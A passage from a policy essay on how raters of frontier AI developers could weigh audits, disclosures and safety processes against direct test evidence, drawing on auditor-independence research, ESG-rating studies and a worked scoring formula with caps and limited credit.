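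| 3: high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties, tampered hardware |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading checks, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

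At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They would test Larkfield's model themselves, but to check the release gate, they would read the policy, interview a few key people about reporting lines, and accept a written assurance that the group had approved the release. They might notice that the group was missing from the organisation chart, but they probably wouldn't discover that it never met.

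At the second level, auditors use the company's documents to plan their work, but base their conclusions mainly on what Brundage and colleagues call direct evidence. They use the term more broadly than a rater who applies it only to a system's behavior, and include decision records and interviews that auditors examine for themselves. This is the first level at which an auditor could do all the checks on Larkfield's release gate. The auditor would still have to assume that the sample was representative and that Larkfield wasn't actively deceiving anyone. If staff had forged the minutes and rehearsed their answers, the auditor could miss the deception.

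Third-level auditors would review major release decisions as the company made them. The fourth level is meant to catch a well-resourced company that is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

In January 2026, they thought only the first level was achievable. They expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year, and said the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended the first level as a minimum for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Some of them work for organisations that test or certify AI, such as METR and UL Solutions, and so have an interest in more auditing, but they openly acknowledge that the cheapest audit can show little.

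### The case for conditional credit

A careless company could copy Larkfield's release policy in an afternoon. To pass a second-level audit, it would need dated decisions for past releases, staff whose separate accounts agree, and test results that an outsider can reproduce. For most companies, the easiest way to produce this evidence is to run the gate. An audited gate is therefore much stronger evidence than a published policy, which is the main argument for conditional credit.

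A rater who adopts this rule has to decide what counts as confirmation. A first-level audit shouldn't earn credit for a process on its own, because its account of the company's conduct comes largely from the company. The audit may also include results from the auditor's own attacks on the model, which a rater can use under any of the three rules because they are direct evidence.

One objection to second-level audits is their cost. Desai (2026), whose company Schellman sells AI assurance, warns in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. However, checking a single claim should cost less than auditing a whole company, and a startup that has released six models has only six approvals to examine.

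### Auditors paid by the company

The company that wants credit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract or future access. This worry also applies to nonprofits that charge nothing but need the company's cooperation.

Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are hired and supervised affects whether they report truthfully. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution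 limit, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

Other industries' rules on auditor independence are hard to apply to AI because auditors have so few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were six AI developers, all paying the same, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work.

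There are few experts, and many hold shares in the companies they might audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning such shares directly and impose a waiting period on people moving between AI developers and auditors. Their third level requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards alternative ways of paying auditors.

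A rater can ask who chose the auditor, who set the scope, who paid, and whether the company could change or block the report. Desai adds that an auditor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped to design the controls. A rater could reasonably give such an audit no credit, because the auditor would be assessing its own work.

### Audits that go out of date

An audit can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, an auditor might find that Larkfield's safety group approved every release up to June. If the head of safety leaves in July and the company starts updating its model every week, that finding is still true, but it is no longer a good guide to whether the group will approve the next release.

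Brundage and colleagues recommend checking things as often as they tend to change. Auditors might examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use automated tools to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. They also want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and to treat the conclusion as expired when those conditions change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

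Anthropic's eleven-month gap shows why annual checks are not enough. If an auditor had confirmed in April 2025 that the company's filters worked on the contractor platforms, somebody could have switched them off in May, and the next annual audit would not have come until April 2026. Automatic monitoring of whether the filters were running could have caught the fault much sooner. A rater should therefore set an expiry date on any credit for a process and withdraw the credit early if the company reports a major change.

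### Good processes aimed at the wrong risk

A company can also follow a process perfectly while the danger lies elsewhere. Larkfield's safety group might study the chatbot's ability to help with biological weapons before every release, but never discuss the AI agent that Larkfield's engineers use, which can change code and reach the internet. An auditor who checked only the pre-release reviews would give Larkfield a clean report. A narrower audit is easier to pass without dealing with the main risk.

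The process also contains judgements that an auditor can't verify by checking records. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When testing the model's capabilities, OpenAI cautiously counted a refusal to do a dangerous task as successful completion, assuming the model could have done it. OpenAI also found that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

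An auditor could confirm that the right people made both decisions at the right time. Whether the second decision was wise depends on how much risk is acceptable and how far anyone can trust the model's alignment. Martino Lena proposes that the EU publish a list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise and require companies to disclose what they chose at each.

A rater can limit the problem by giving credit only for the risks that the process covers. If the safety group considers only biological weapons, its record might support the biological weapons part of a rating but should not affect the cyberattack part.

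### Outside checking at the end of 2026

Most outside access to AI companies still depends on their consent, although governments have begun to acquire powers of their own.

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose evidence about it and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. As enacted, the law doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, and must not make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

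California also has to decide how detailed a framework must be, which will determine how much an auditor can check. An auditor could use dates to disprove "The safety group approves each model before release," but not "We involve safety experts as appropriate." The field is also small. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. The Office's powers could help a rater a great deal, but only once it uses them and publishes what it finds.

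In the UK, testing before release still depends on the developer granting access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, but its chief executive promised a few days later to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

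The external auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. That is the right question for conditional credit because it concerns what the company does, not what it has written. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, either a three-week review based on company statements or a year-long investigation could satisfy it.

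On 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

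The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* that these areas have not yet been fully defined. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. If Larkfield had signed the accord, a rater should give it no credit in January for having hired an auditor, because the contract would be only another document until the auditor reported what it had examined and found.

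### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An audit protects users only if somebody fixes the faults it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and testing organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding.

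Companies may not have ignored all of the 86% of warnings that had no documented response. A company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without mentioning who had found the fault, would also count as having no documented response. Outsiders can't tell such a company from one that did nothing.

Governments did not make up for this shortfall. The researchers found a documented effect on policy for 40 of a wider set of 211 findings about possible hazards, and only one of the 40 involved binding action. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs and finance, the Belfer Center researchers recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes.

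A rater doesn't have to wait for such procedures. The auditor of Larkfield's release gate can ask for every outside finding from the past two years, along with what the safety group did about each one and when. If a finding describes an attack on the model, testers can also rerun the attack on the current version to see whether it still works.

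## How developers respond to each rule

An auditor can find out what Larkfield did, but a rating also affects what Larkfield does next. Once the rating depends on policies or release gates, the company has a reason to change them, and a document that used to indicate a safe developer may stop doing so.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can inform a listener only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Larkfield wants a high grade whether or not its model is safe, so a rater learns nothing when Larkfield announces that safety is its highest priority. The same sentence in a memo to Larkfield's engineers may inform them, because the company wants them to know what it will reward.

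A costly signal is an action that is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality they want to show. Michael Spence's 1973 example was education. Employers could use a degree to identify able workers, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able workers found it easier to finish. An eighty-page framework may be expensive, but it costs safe and unsafe developers about the same, so the expense doesn't help a rater tell them apart.

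A working release gate is more like Spence's degree. Suppose the gate costs a safe developer only $1 million a year in delays, because its models usually pass, and an unsafe developer $6 million, because its models often fail. If a better grade brings in $3 million, only the safe developer gains by running the gate.

If the grade were worth $8 million, both developers would run the gate. Raters could no longer use it to tell them apart, but the unsafe developer would now hold back dangerous models, which is what users want. The reward backfires only if faking a gate is cheaper than running one, so the amount of credit should depend on how hard the auditors are to fool.

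### How a reward makes a document uninformative

Suppose there are 100 safe developers and 100 unsafe ones, and no rater gives credit for safety frameworks. Sixty of the safe developers and 20 of the unsafe ones publish a framework because their staff use it. A popular rater then starts awarding points for frameworks. Writing one costs $100,000 and the points bring in $1 million, so nearly all the developers publish one.

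| | Safe developers that publish | Unsafe developers that publish | Chance that a publisher is safe | Chance that a non-publisher is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 60 | 20 | 75% | 33% |
| After the reward | 98 | 96 | 51% | 33% |

A framework has gone from good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3, to almost none, with a ratio of about 1.02, even though no developer has become safer or more dangerous. A rater who measured the ratio before introducing the reward and kept using it would overestimate the average publisher by nearly 25 percentage points.

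The disqualifier-only rule doesn't prevent empty frameworks, because a 10-point deduction for lacking a framework gives Larkfield the same reason to write one as a 10-point reward for having one. But under this rule, the rater doesn't treat an empty framework as a good sign, and developers gain nothing by adding more documents once they have met the minimum. A missing framework is also still as informative as before, although only six developers now lack one, and this seems to favour the rule.

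### Effort moves to what earns points

Suppose Larkfield scored 50 for its tests and 50 for its documents before it wrote its framework, and it has ten months of staff time available. A month of writing adds 4 points to its document score, while a month of work on safeguards adds only 1 point to its test score, because jailbreaks are hard to prevent. With equal weights, ten months of writing raises the grade from 50 to 70, while ten months of safeguard work raises it to 55. A manager who cares only about the grade will choose writing, which won't make the model safer.

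Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. When two tasks compete for the same person's effort, a strong reward for the one that is easier to measure draws effort away from the other. An employer may then do better with a weaker reward, or a fixed wage. One of their examples was paying teachers by test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect what the tests left out.

The same result is a problem for a rating based only on tests. If Larkfield earns points only for resisting a known set of jailbreaks, it has less reason to watch for misuse after release or to study dangers that nobody tests for. Varying the tests without notice helps, but only with dangers that somebody knows how to test for.

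The loss to safeguards should be smaller at a rich company, which can hire writers without taking anyone off safeguard work. It should be greatest where the same few people write the documentation and work on the safeguards.

### Evidence from ESG ratings

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings are the closest existing equivalent to a large trial of additive scoring. Raters give companies points for policies as well as outcomes, and many investors use the ratings to choose shares.

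Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, studied 300 firms that the rating company Sustainalytics scored every month from August 2009 to September 2019. Their data included nearly 1.8 million monthly scores, each for one firm on one criterion. Sustainalytics sometimes changed how much a criterion counted towards the overall rating. When a criterion's weight rose by one percentage point, firms' scores on it rose by about 0.9 points out of 100 in the same month. When a criterion's weight fell, firms' scores on it didn't change in response.

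A firm can write a policy within a month, but rebuilding a factory takes longer. The increase was largest for criteria about preparedness, such as having a policy on money laundering. Sustainalytics also showed firms a draft of their ratings and asked for comments, which gave them a chance to send in new paperwork.

To find out whether conduct had improved too, Cornaggia and Cornaggia isolated the part of each score that moved with the weights. That part did not predict how many damaging incidents a firm would be involved in over the next year, and it had almost no relationship with how the firm handled toxic chemicals over the following two years.

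The average effect was small, at 0.9 points. Many criteria usually score either 0 or 100, so this could mean that about one firm in a hundred went from 0 to 100. Sustainalytics may also have changed how it measured a criterion when it changed the weight, although this wouldn't explain why scores tended to rise. The increase was not statistically significant for governance criteria alone, which most resemble AI companies' policies. The study is good evidence that some firms produce paperwork when it earns points, but we can't use it to estimate how many AI developers would.

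A policy written to raise a rating could still lead to better conduct later. Bams and van der Kroft (2022), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, tested this with data on 7,232 firms from 2003 to 2020. They separated what firms promised, through reports, policies, activities and targets, from what they achieved, such as lower emissions and fewer controversies. Three agencies' ratings rose with promises but not with achievements. If anything, firms that promised more performed worse later, even after 15 years. They concluded that empty promises had inflated the ratings.

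Bams and van der Kroft have since changed their minds about the promises, which they now call aspirations. *Tilting the wrong firms?* (2026) extended the data to 9,130 firms and to 2022. Ratings from four agencies still rose with aspirations, and had either no relationship or a slightly negative one with performance. But aspirations from the most recent four years did predict better performance. Firms followed through most clearly on green investment, which they could carry out quickly, and showed little sign of following through on business ethics, labour practices or privacy.

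Anyone who cites the 2022 result should therefore cite the later one too. The two results fit the theory of cheap talk fairly well, because firms kept their promises best where investors were attentive and could see the results. AI governance pledges are more like promises about ethics and privacy, since outsiders can rarely see whether a company has kept them.

*What you see is not what you get* (Kathan, Utz and colleagues, 2025) found 417 cases of greenwashing, in which a company presents itself as greener than it is, among 848 European companies between 2015 and 2023. Companies in the top quarter of ESG scores from the data provider LSEG accounted for 246 of these cases, and those in the bottom quarter for 23. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a company that makes no green claims can't exaggerate them, and large companies tend to get both higher scores and more scrutiny.

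The same researchers also compared claims with measured impact. Mirova's *What You See Is Not What You Get* reports that LSEG's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with companies' environmental claims and −0.26 with their actual environmental performance. Claimed performance improved by roughly 40% over the period, while real performance hardly changed. The first correlation is unsurprising, because the measure of claims included policies and targets of the kind that LSEG scores. The negative correlation is more worrying for anyone who uses these scores to find clean companies, because companies with higher scores tended to perform worse.

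### Good marks and bad marks

KLD, an American rating agency, marked companies' environmental "strengths" and "concerns" separately, so researchers could compare the value of praise and criticism. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, matched the marks of 588 companies from 1991 to 2003 with government records. Each additional concern was associated with 69% higher fines two years later and a rise in the chance of a major spill from 14.0% to 16.6%. Concerns still predicted 50% higher fines after the researchers controlled for each company's earlier fines. The total number of strengths was not reliably associated with any of the outcomes.

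This is the most direct support for letting bad marks count for more than good ones. However, several of the bad marks recorded actual pollution or penalties, while the good marks included recycling and pollution-prevention programmes. The result may only mean that past harm predicts future harm better than programmes predict its absence. That would be a reason to rely on direct evidence, but not to lower a grade for a missing policy.

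Good ratings from KLD may even have made some companies behave worse. KLD rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos of Brigham Young University report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that companies given this rating cut their donations by about a quarter, from more than 2% of profits to about 1.5%, while companies that didn't receive it didn't change their giving.

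Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers were afraid of looking too generous to shareholders. The sample was 379 firms from the 1990s, and they don't expect the same drop today, according to BYU Marriott (2022). Since giving fell to roughly the level that KLD required, some firms may also have seen no point in exceeding it. The study covered only charity, and KLD was rewarding actual gifts, so the study is more useful as a warning about thresholds than as evidence about documentation. If a rater requires only that fewer than one in ten jailbreaks succeed, a developer whose rate is one in twenty gets no reward for keeping it that low.

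Poor ratings had a more useful effect. In *Shamed and Able*, Chatterji and Toffel used a rating agency's expansion to more companies to study the environmental performance of more than 650 American firms. Poorly rated firms improved most where improvement was cheap. They also cut toxic emissions more than well-rated or unrated firms did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015).

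Penalties can therefore change what companies do, at least when the companies can afford to improve. But AI developers can often escape a bad mark by keeping quiet, which polluters couldn't do because the American government requires factories to report toxic emissions.

### Why silence pays under the disqualifier-only rule

Suppose Larkfield has pledged to test every model before release, and there is a 10% chance that it will break the pledge and the rater will find out and deduct 20 points. The pledge therefore lowers Larkfield's score by 2 points on average and can never raise it. If the rater doesn't penalise companies that make no pledge, the easiest response is to withdraw the pledge.

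Larkfield could also reword the pledge from "we will test every model" to "we aim to test models where appropriate", so that nobody could prove a breach. Or it could stop keeping dated test records, so that an auditor would have nothing to compare with the release dates. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its pledge to pause, but a rating that penalised only broken promises would give every developer one more reason to drop its own pledges.

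Companies sometimes hide good news when they expect criticism. Carlos and Lewis studied 18 years of data on companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which recognises the most sustainable 10% of firms in each industry. According to *Green hush*, companies facing boycotts, protests or similar threats to their reputation became less likely to publicise their place in the index. These firms had earned the recognition, so a rater can't assume that a quiet company has nothing good to report.

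In theory, developers shouldn't stay silent for long. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers with good products will disclose their quality, which makes buyers think worse of those who don't. Suppose five developers have jailbreak rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and each can prove its rate or say nothing, but can't lie. If all five are silent, buyers assume the average, 6%, so the developers at 2% and 4% gain by publishing. Buyers then expect 8% from the other three, so the developer at 6% gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 9%, so the developer at 8% also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the last silent developer has the worst rate.

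The argument depends on buyers knowing that every developer has a figure to disclose. Suppose three more developers have never run the test, and buyers expect them to average 6%. The developers at 8% and 10% can now benefit from staying silent, because buyers will expect the five silent developers to average 7.2%.

Disclosures also have to be easy to make and to check, and buyers have to notice which developers don't disclose. These conditions are hard to meet for a claim such as "our safety committee is independent", so a rater who wants developers to disclose their governance will have to penalize those that don't.

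### Testing the remedies

The most important remedy is to penalise silence at least as much as an admitted flaw. Suppose the rater deducts 10 points from a developer that admits it skipped a promised test and nothing from one that won't answer. A developer that skipped the test will refuse to answer. If the rater also deducts 10 points for silence, the developer no longer gains by hiding the flaw.

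This also removes the advantage of not checking records. Larkfield loses 10 points if it checks and finds a skipped test, but nothing if it finds that no test was skipped. It also loses 10 points if it never checks or has no records. Checking therefore can't leave it worse off, provided the rater treats missing records as silence.

The rater should label these deductions "not disclosed", so that readers don't mistake them for faults that somebody found. A company is also justified in withholding some details, such as how it guards its model weights. It should be able to satisfy the rule by showing those details to an auditor in confidence.

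A rater can fairly penalise developers for silence only if it tells them which questions they must answer. At a minimum, it could ask which models the release policy covers, who can stop a release, which tests the company ran and when, and what it did about faults that outsiders reported. Each answer has to be specific enough that records could show it to be false, which rules out phrases like "where appropriate". A developer could also answer that it has no such policy, though this may reveal a flaw.

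A fixed list prevents developers from avoiding a difficult subject by making no promise about it. Promises beyond the list are harder to handle, because cautious developers won't make any if they lose points for breaking them, but without a penalty there is little reason to believe the promises. A reasonable compromise is to let developers openly withdraw an extra promise before it applies, but to penalise them for claiming to have kept one that they broke.

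Developers also need a reason to report breaches that nobody else has noticed. Suppose Larkfield loses 5 points if it reports a breach, and 20 if it hides the breach and somebody finds out. With a 10% chance of discovery, Larkfield loses an average of only 2 points by hiding it. Reporting becomes the better choice when the chance of discovery is above 25%. If the rater can't raise the chance above 10%, the penalty for hiding a breach would have to exceed 50 points, or the penalty for reporting one would have to fall below 2.

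A developer that breaks a promise should be exempt from a penalty only if it reports the breach before an outsider raises it, fixes the cause, and doesn't keep repeating the breach. Exempting every promptly reported breach would be simpler, and would resemble the legal protection for repairs made after an accident, but a developer could then break any promise without penalty by admitting it afterwards.

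The exemption can cover only the broken promise. If Larkfield reports that its filters were off for a month, the model's rating for that month has to reflect this to be accurate. Larkfield may still get a lower rating by reporting a serious fault, and no scoring rule can completely remove the incentive to hide one. The rater can at least avoid ranking Larkfield below a competitor that has disclosed nothing.

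### Developers that build real processes

None of these remedies rewards a developer for doing more than the minimum. Suppose Larkfield's release gate would cost $1 million a year to run, and each point on its rating brings in $200,000. The gate catches some faults that testers would otherwise have found, which raises the test score by 2 points, worth $400,000. Under the disqualifier-only rule, that gain is too small to cover the gate's cost. A conditional credit of 5 points for an audited gate would add $1 million, bringing the total to $1.4 million, which is more than the gate costs.

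Larkfield may run the gate anyway to avoid accidents, lawsuits and the loss of worried customers. The case for credit is strongest where a process has benefits that tests don't show, as with a team that responds quickly to new attacks. But the credit also makes it worthwhile for a dishonest developer to spend up to $1 million a year deceiving the auditor. If a convincing fake costs less than that, the rater needs a better audit or a smaller credit.

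A rule with only penalties may also discourage cooperation. A developer that can only lose points by letting an auditor read its files has little reason to allow it, unless refusing lowers its rating as much as a bad finding would. Only five of the nine companies in the summer AI Safety Index returned its survey, even though returning it earned credit. The defensible version of the disqualifier-only rule does give developers a reason to cooperate, because a rater who discounts unverified tests can remove the discount after an audit.

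A credit that requires a full audit would go mainly to large companies rather than small developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their most limited audit would cost at least $300,000. Checking one claim would cost less, and the rater could give credit for that claim alone.

The minimum disclosures also take up a larger share of a small company's time. If they take ten working days, that is almost 1% of a year's work for a startup with five employees, but negligible for a company with 2,000. A framework that took 200 days to write would use up nearly a fifth of the startup's year. The list of disclosures should therefore be short and limited to facts the company already has. A startup without a safety committee can write in one line that its two founders approve every release, and a rater can check this against the release log.

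## Writing the scoring rule, with worked examples

A rater still has to combine tests, disclosures, breaches and audits into one score. The procedure below first sets a score using direct evidence from tests, which documents can then only adjust. Its point values are illustrative. A rater should publish its own before it collects any evidence, because it could otherwise pick values that suit a particular developer.

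### Scoring the direct evidence

The rater gives the model a score from 0 to 100 for each risk the rating covers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, by averaging the tests of that risk. The direct score, D, is the lowest of these:

D = the lowest of the risk scores

Suppose Larkfield's model scores 80 for biological weapons and 50 for cyberattacks. D is 50, the lower score, although the average is 65. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review of ways to build composite indices, supports treating scores within a domain differently from scores across domains. It accepts plain averaging within a domain if the indicators are close substitutes, but recommends limiting or barring offsets between domains that can't replace each other. Two sets of cyberattack questions can replace each other fairly well, but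 a model's refusal to help hackers doesn't protect anyone from a biological weapon.

A rater can be stricter within a single risk too. The software in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) tests a model on each item under several conditions and has a worst-case setting that keeps only the lowest result. A model that scores 90, 85 and 20 on the same item gets 20 instead of the average, 65. This makes sense for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep trying until something works, but it is too harsh for accidents, because ordinary users don't look for the worst conditions.

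If the overall rating is the lowest of ten risk scores, one unlucky test result can decide it, so the rater should publish all ten scores and repeat the tests that produced the lowest. If a risk has no usable test, the rater should leave the model unrated or publish a rating whose title names only the risks tested.

### Discounting doubtful results

The rater then reduces the score if nobody has confirmed the tests behind it:

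E = D × (1 − d)

The discount, d, is zero if an outside team has repeated the tests on the current version. It might be 0.2 if only the developer has vouched for the results, which would lower Larkfield's score from 50 to 40 until somebody verifies its tests. If some tests are more reliable than others, the rater should discount each risk score separately before choosing the lowest.

A percentage discount takes more points off high scores than low ones. A 20% discount lowers a score of 90 by 18 points and a score of 10 by only 2. This is reasonable, because developers have little motive to invent bad results. But if nobody can tell which version of the model the testers used, the rater should leave the result out instead of discounting it.

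No formula can supply the right value of d. Diemert and Weber make a similar point about numerical confidence in safety cases, asking why 0.93 should be acceptable when 0.92 is not. A rater can avoid false precision by using only a few fixed discounts, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and describing what qualifies for each one.

### Applying caps

The next step limits the score of any model with a named defect:

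F = the lowest of E and every cap that applies

Caps are necessary because changing the weights in an average can't stop high document scores from making up for failed tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes a short proof. Suppose tests make up 80% of a score and documents 20%. A model that scores 0 on tests and 100 on documents gets 20, so it ranks above a model that scores 10 on both and gets 10. A similar example exists for any test weight below 100%. The paper concludes that an average may be used to rank systems that already meet an essential requirement, but should not be used to decide whether they meet it.

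Averages that penalise imbalance have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. Larkfield scored 50 on tests and 90 on documents, so its geometric mean is 67, compared with an ordinary average of 70. The documents still raise its rating 17 points above its test score.

Each cap needs a named defect, a standard of evidence for it, and a condition for removing the cap. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a US government agency, has comparable rules for rating nursing homes in its *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023). If an audit finds that a home has recorded schizophrenia diagnoses inaccurately, CMS cuts the home's quality rating to one star for six months and restores it only after verifying that the home has corrected the problem. CMS also displays citations that a home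 disputes but leaves them out of the rating until the dispute is over.

A deduction can lower many more ratings than a cap, as CMS's separate ratings of hospitals show. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025) limits hospitals in the worst quarter for safety to four stars out of five in 2026. From 2027, these hospitals will instead lose one star if they have more than one. On 2024 data, the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the deduction would have lowered 459, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*. CMS applied the cap in its 2026 ratings but didn't say how many hospitals lost a star, TechTarget reports.

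CMS is penalising poor safety results here rather than missing documents, but an AI rater faces the same choice between a cap and a deduction. A cap suits a defect that makes a high rating hard to believe, such as having no way to learn about incidents. A deduction suits a defect that makes every model more dangerous, including those that already test badly.

Small percentage penalties often fail to stop strengths elsewhere from offsetting serious failures. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries, uses penalties for this purpose. It deducts 4% of a country's score for one documented case of a government using AI that poses unacceptable risks, rising to 10% for four or more. A country with 90 points and four cases would keep 81, and still finish above a country with 80 points and none.

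### Adding limited credit

In the last step, the rater may add credit, k, for a process that an auditor has seen operating:

R = the lowest of F + k, 100 and every cap that applies

R is the published rating. Under conditional credit, k can range from 0 to a fixed limit, here 5 points, while under the disqualifier-only rule it is always 0. Larkfield's rating returns to 50 once outsiders confirm its tests, and an audited release gate could raise it to 55.

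The nursing-home ratings follow a similar order. CMS starts with the stars a home earned from on-site inspections. It adds a star if the home has five stars for staffing and subtracts one if it has one star, then does the same for quality measures such as falls and pressure ulcers. A home with one star for inspections can gain at most one star in total, because CMS doesn't want other data to outweigh what trained inspectors saw. A home without an inspection rating gets no overall rating, even if CMS has its staffing data.

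The staffing star is the closest equivalent to conditional credit, because it rewards how a home operates, and CMS audits the payroll data behind it. It is worth one star in five, which is far more than 5 points in 100.

The formula for R applies the caps a second time because credit could otherwise lift a model above them, as the nursing-home rules allow. If CMS flags a home for abuse, it limits the home's inspection rating to two stars, but five-star ratings for staffing and quality could still bring the overall rating to four.

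### Two developers compared

Developer A scores 55 on direct evidence and 95 on process. Developer B scores 75 on direct evidence and 50 on process, and has no process for handling incidents, so the rater sets a cap of 70. Outsiders have confirmed both developers' tests, so the rater applies no discount. Only A has an audited process that earns the full 5 points of credit.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
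| Additive scoring, equal weights | 75 | 62.5 |
| Disqualifier-only rule | 55 | 70 |
| Conditional credit of up to 5 points | 60 | 70 |
| Lower of the two scores | 55 | 50 |

Additive scoring puts A first, although B's model did 20 points better in tests. The disqualifier-only rule and conditional credit both put B first.

The bottom row resembles the South African star system, in which a workplace needed both good procedures and few injuries. Under this rule, documents can never raise a score, but A ranks first because B's mediocre documents lower its score to 50. A rater who wants test results to decide the order should therefore limit a rating only for specific defects, not for a low general document score.

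The order also depends on the numbers the rater chooses. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Number changed | A overtakes B if it is |
|---|---|
| Weight of process in additive scoring | above about 31% |
| B's cap, with no credit for A | below 55 |
| B's cap, with 5 points of credit for A | below 60 |
| A's credit, with B's cap at 70 | above 15 points |
| Discount on B's tests, with no credit for A | above about 27% |
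| Discount on B's tests, with 5 points of credit for A | above 20% |

If process has a weight of w, A scores 55 + 40w and B scores 75 − 25w, so they tie when w is 4/13, or about 31%. B ranks first at a weight of 25% and A ranks first at 35%, but a rater would have trouble defending 35% over 25%.

The 5-point credit is well short of the 15 points A needs to catch B, so a small mistake about A's process can't change the order. The order is more sensitive to the cap. If the rater set the cap at 58, B would beat A by 58 to 55 without the credit but lose by 60 to 58 with it. A cap below 55 would imply that lacking an incident process makes B's model less safe than A's, which scored 20 points lower in tests. The rater should be willing to state that judgment in words before choosing such a cap.

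### Recalculating the AI Safety Index

A rough version of the disqualifier-only rule can also be tried on the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Of its six domains, risk assessment and current harms come closest to direct evidence. The recalculation averages these two grades, and the published overall score can lower this average but not raise it.

On the Index's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7. Anthropic therefore averages 2.50, which replaces its published score of 2.66.

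| Company | Risk assessment, current harms | Average | Published score | Recalculated | Adjusted for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, B- | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
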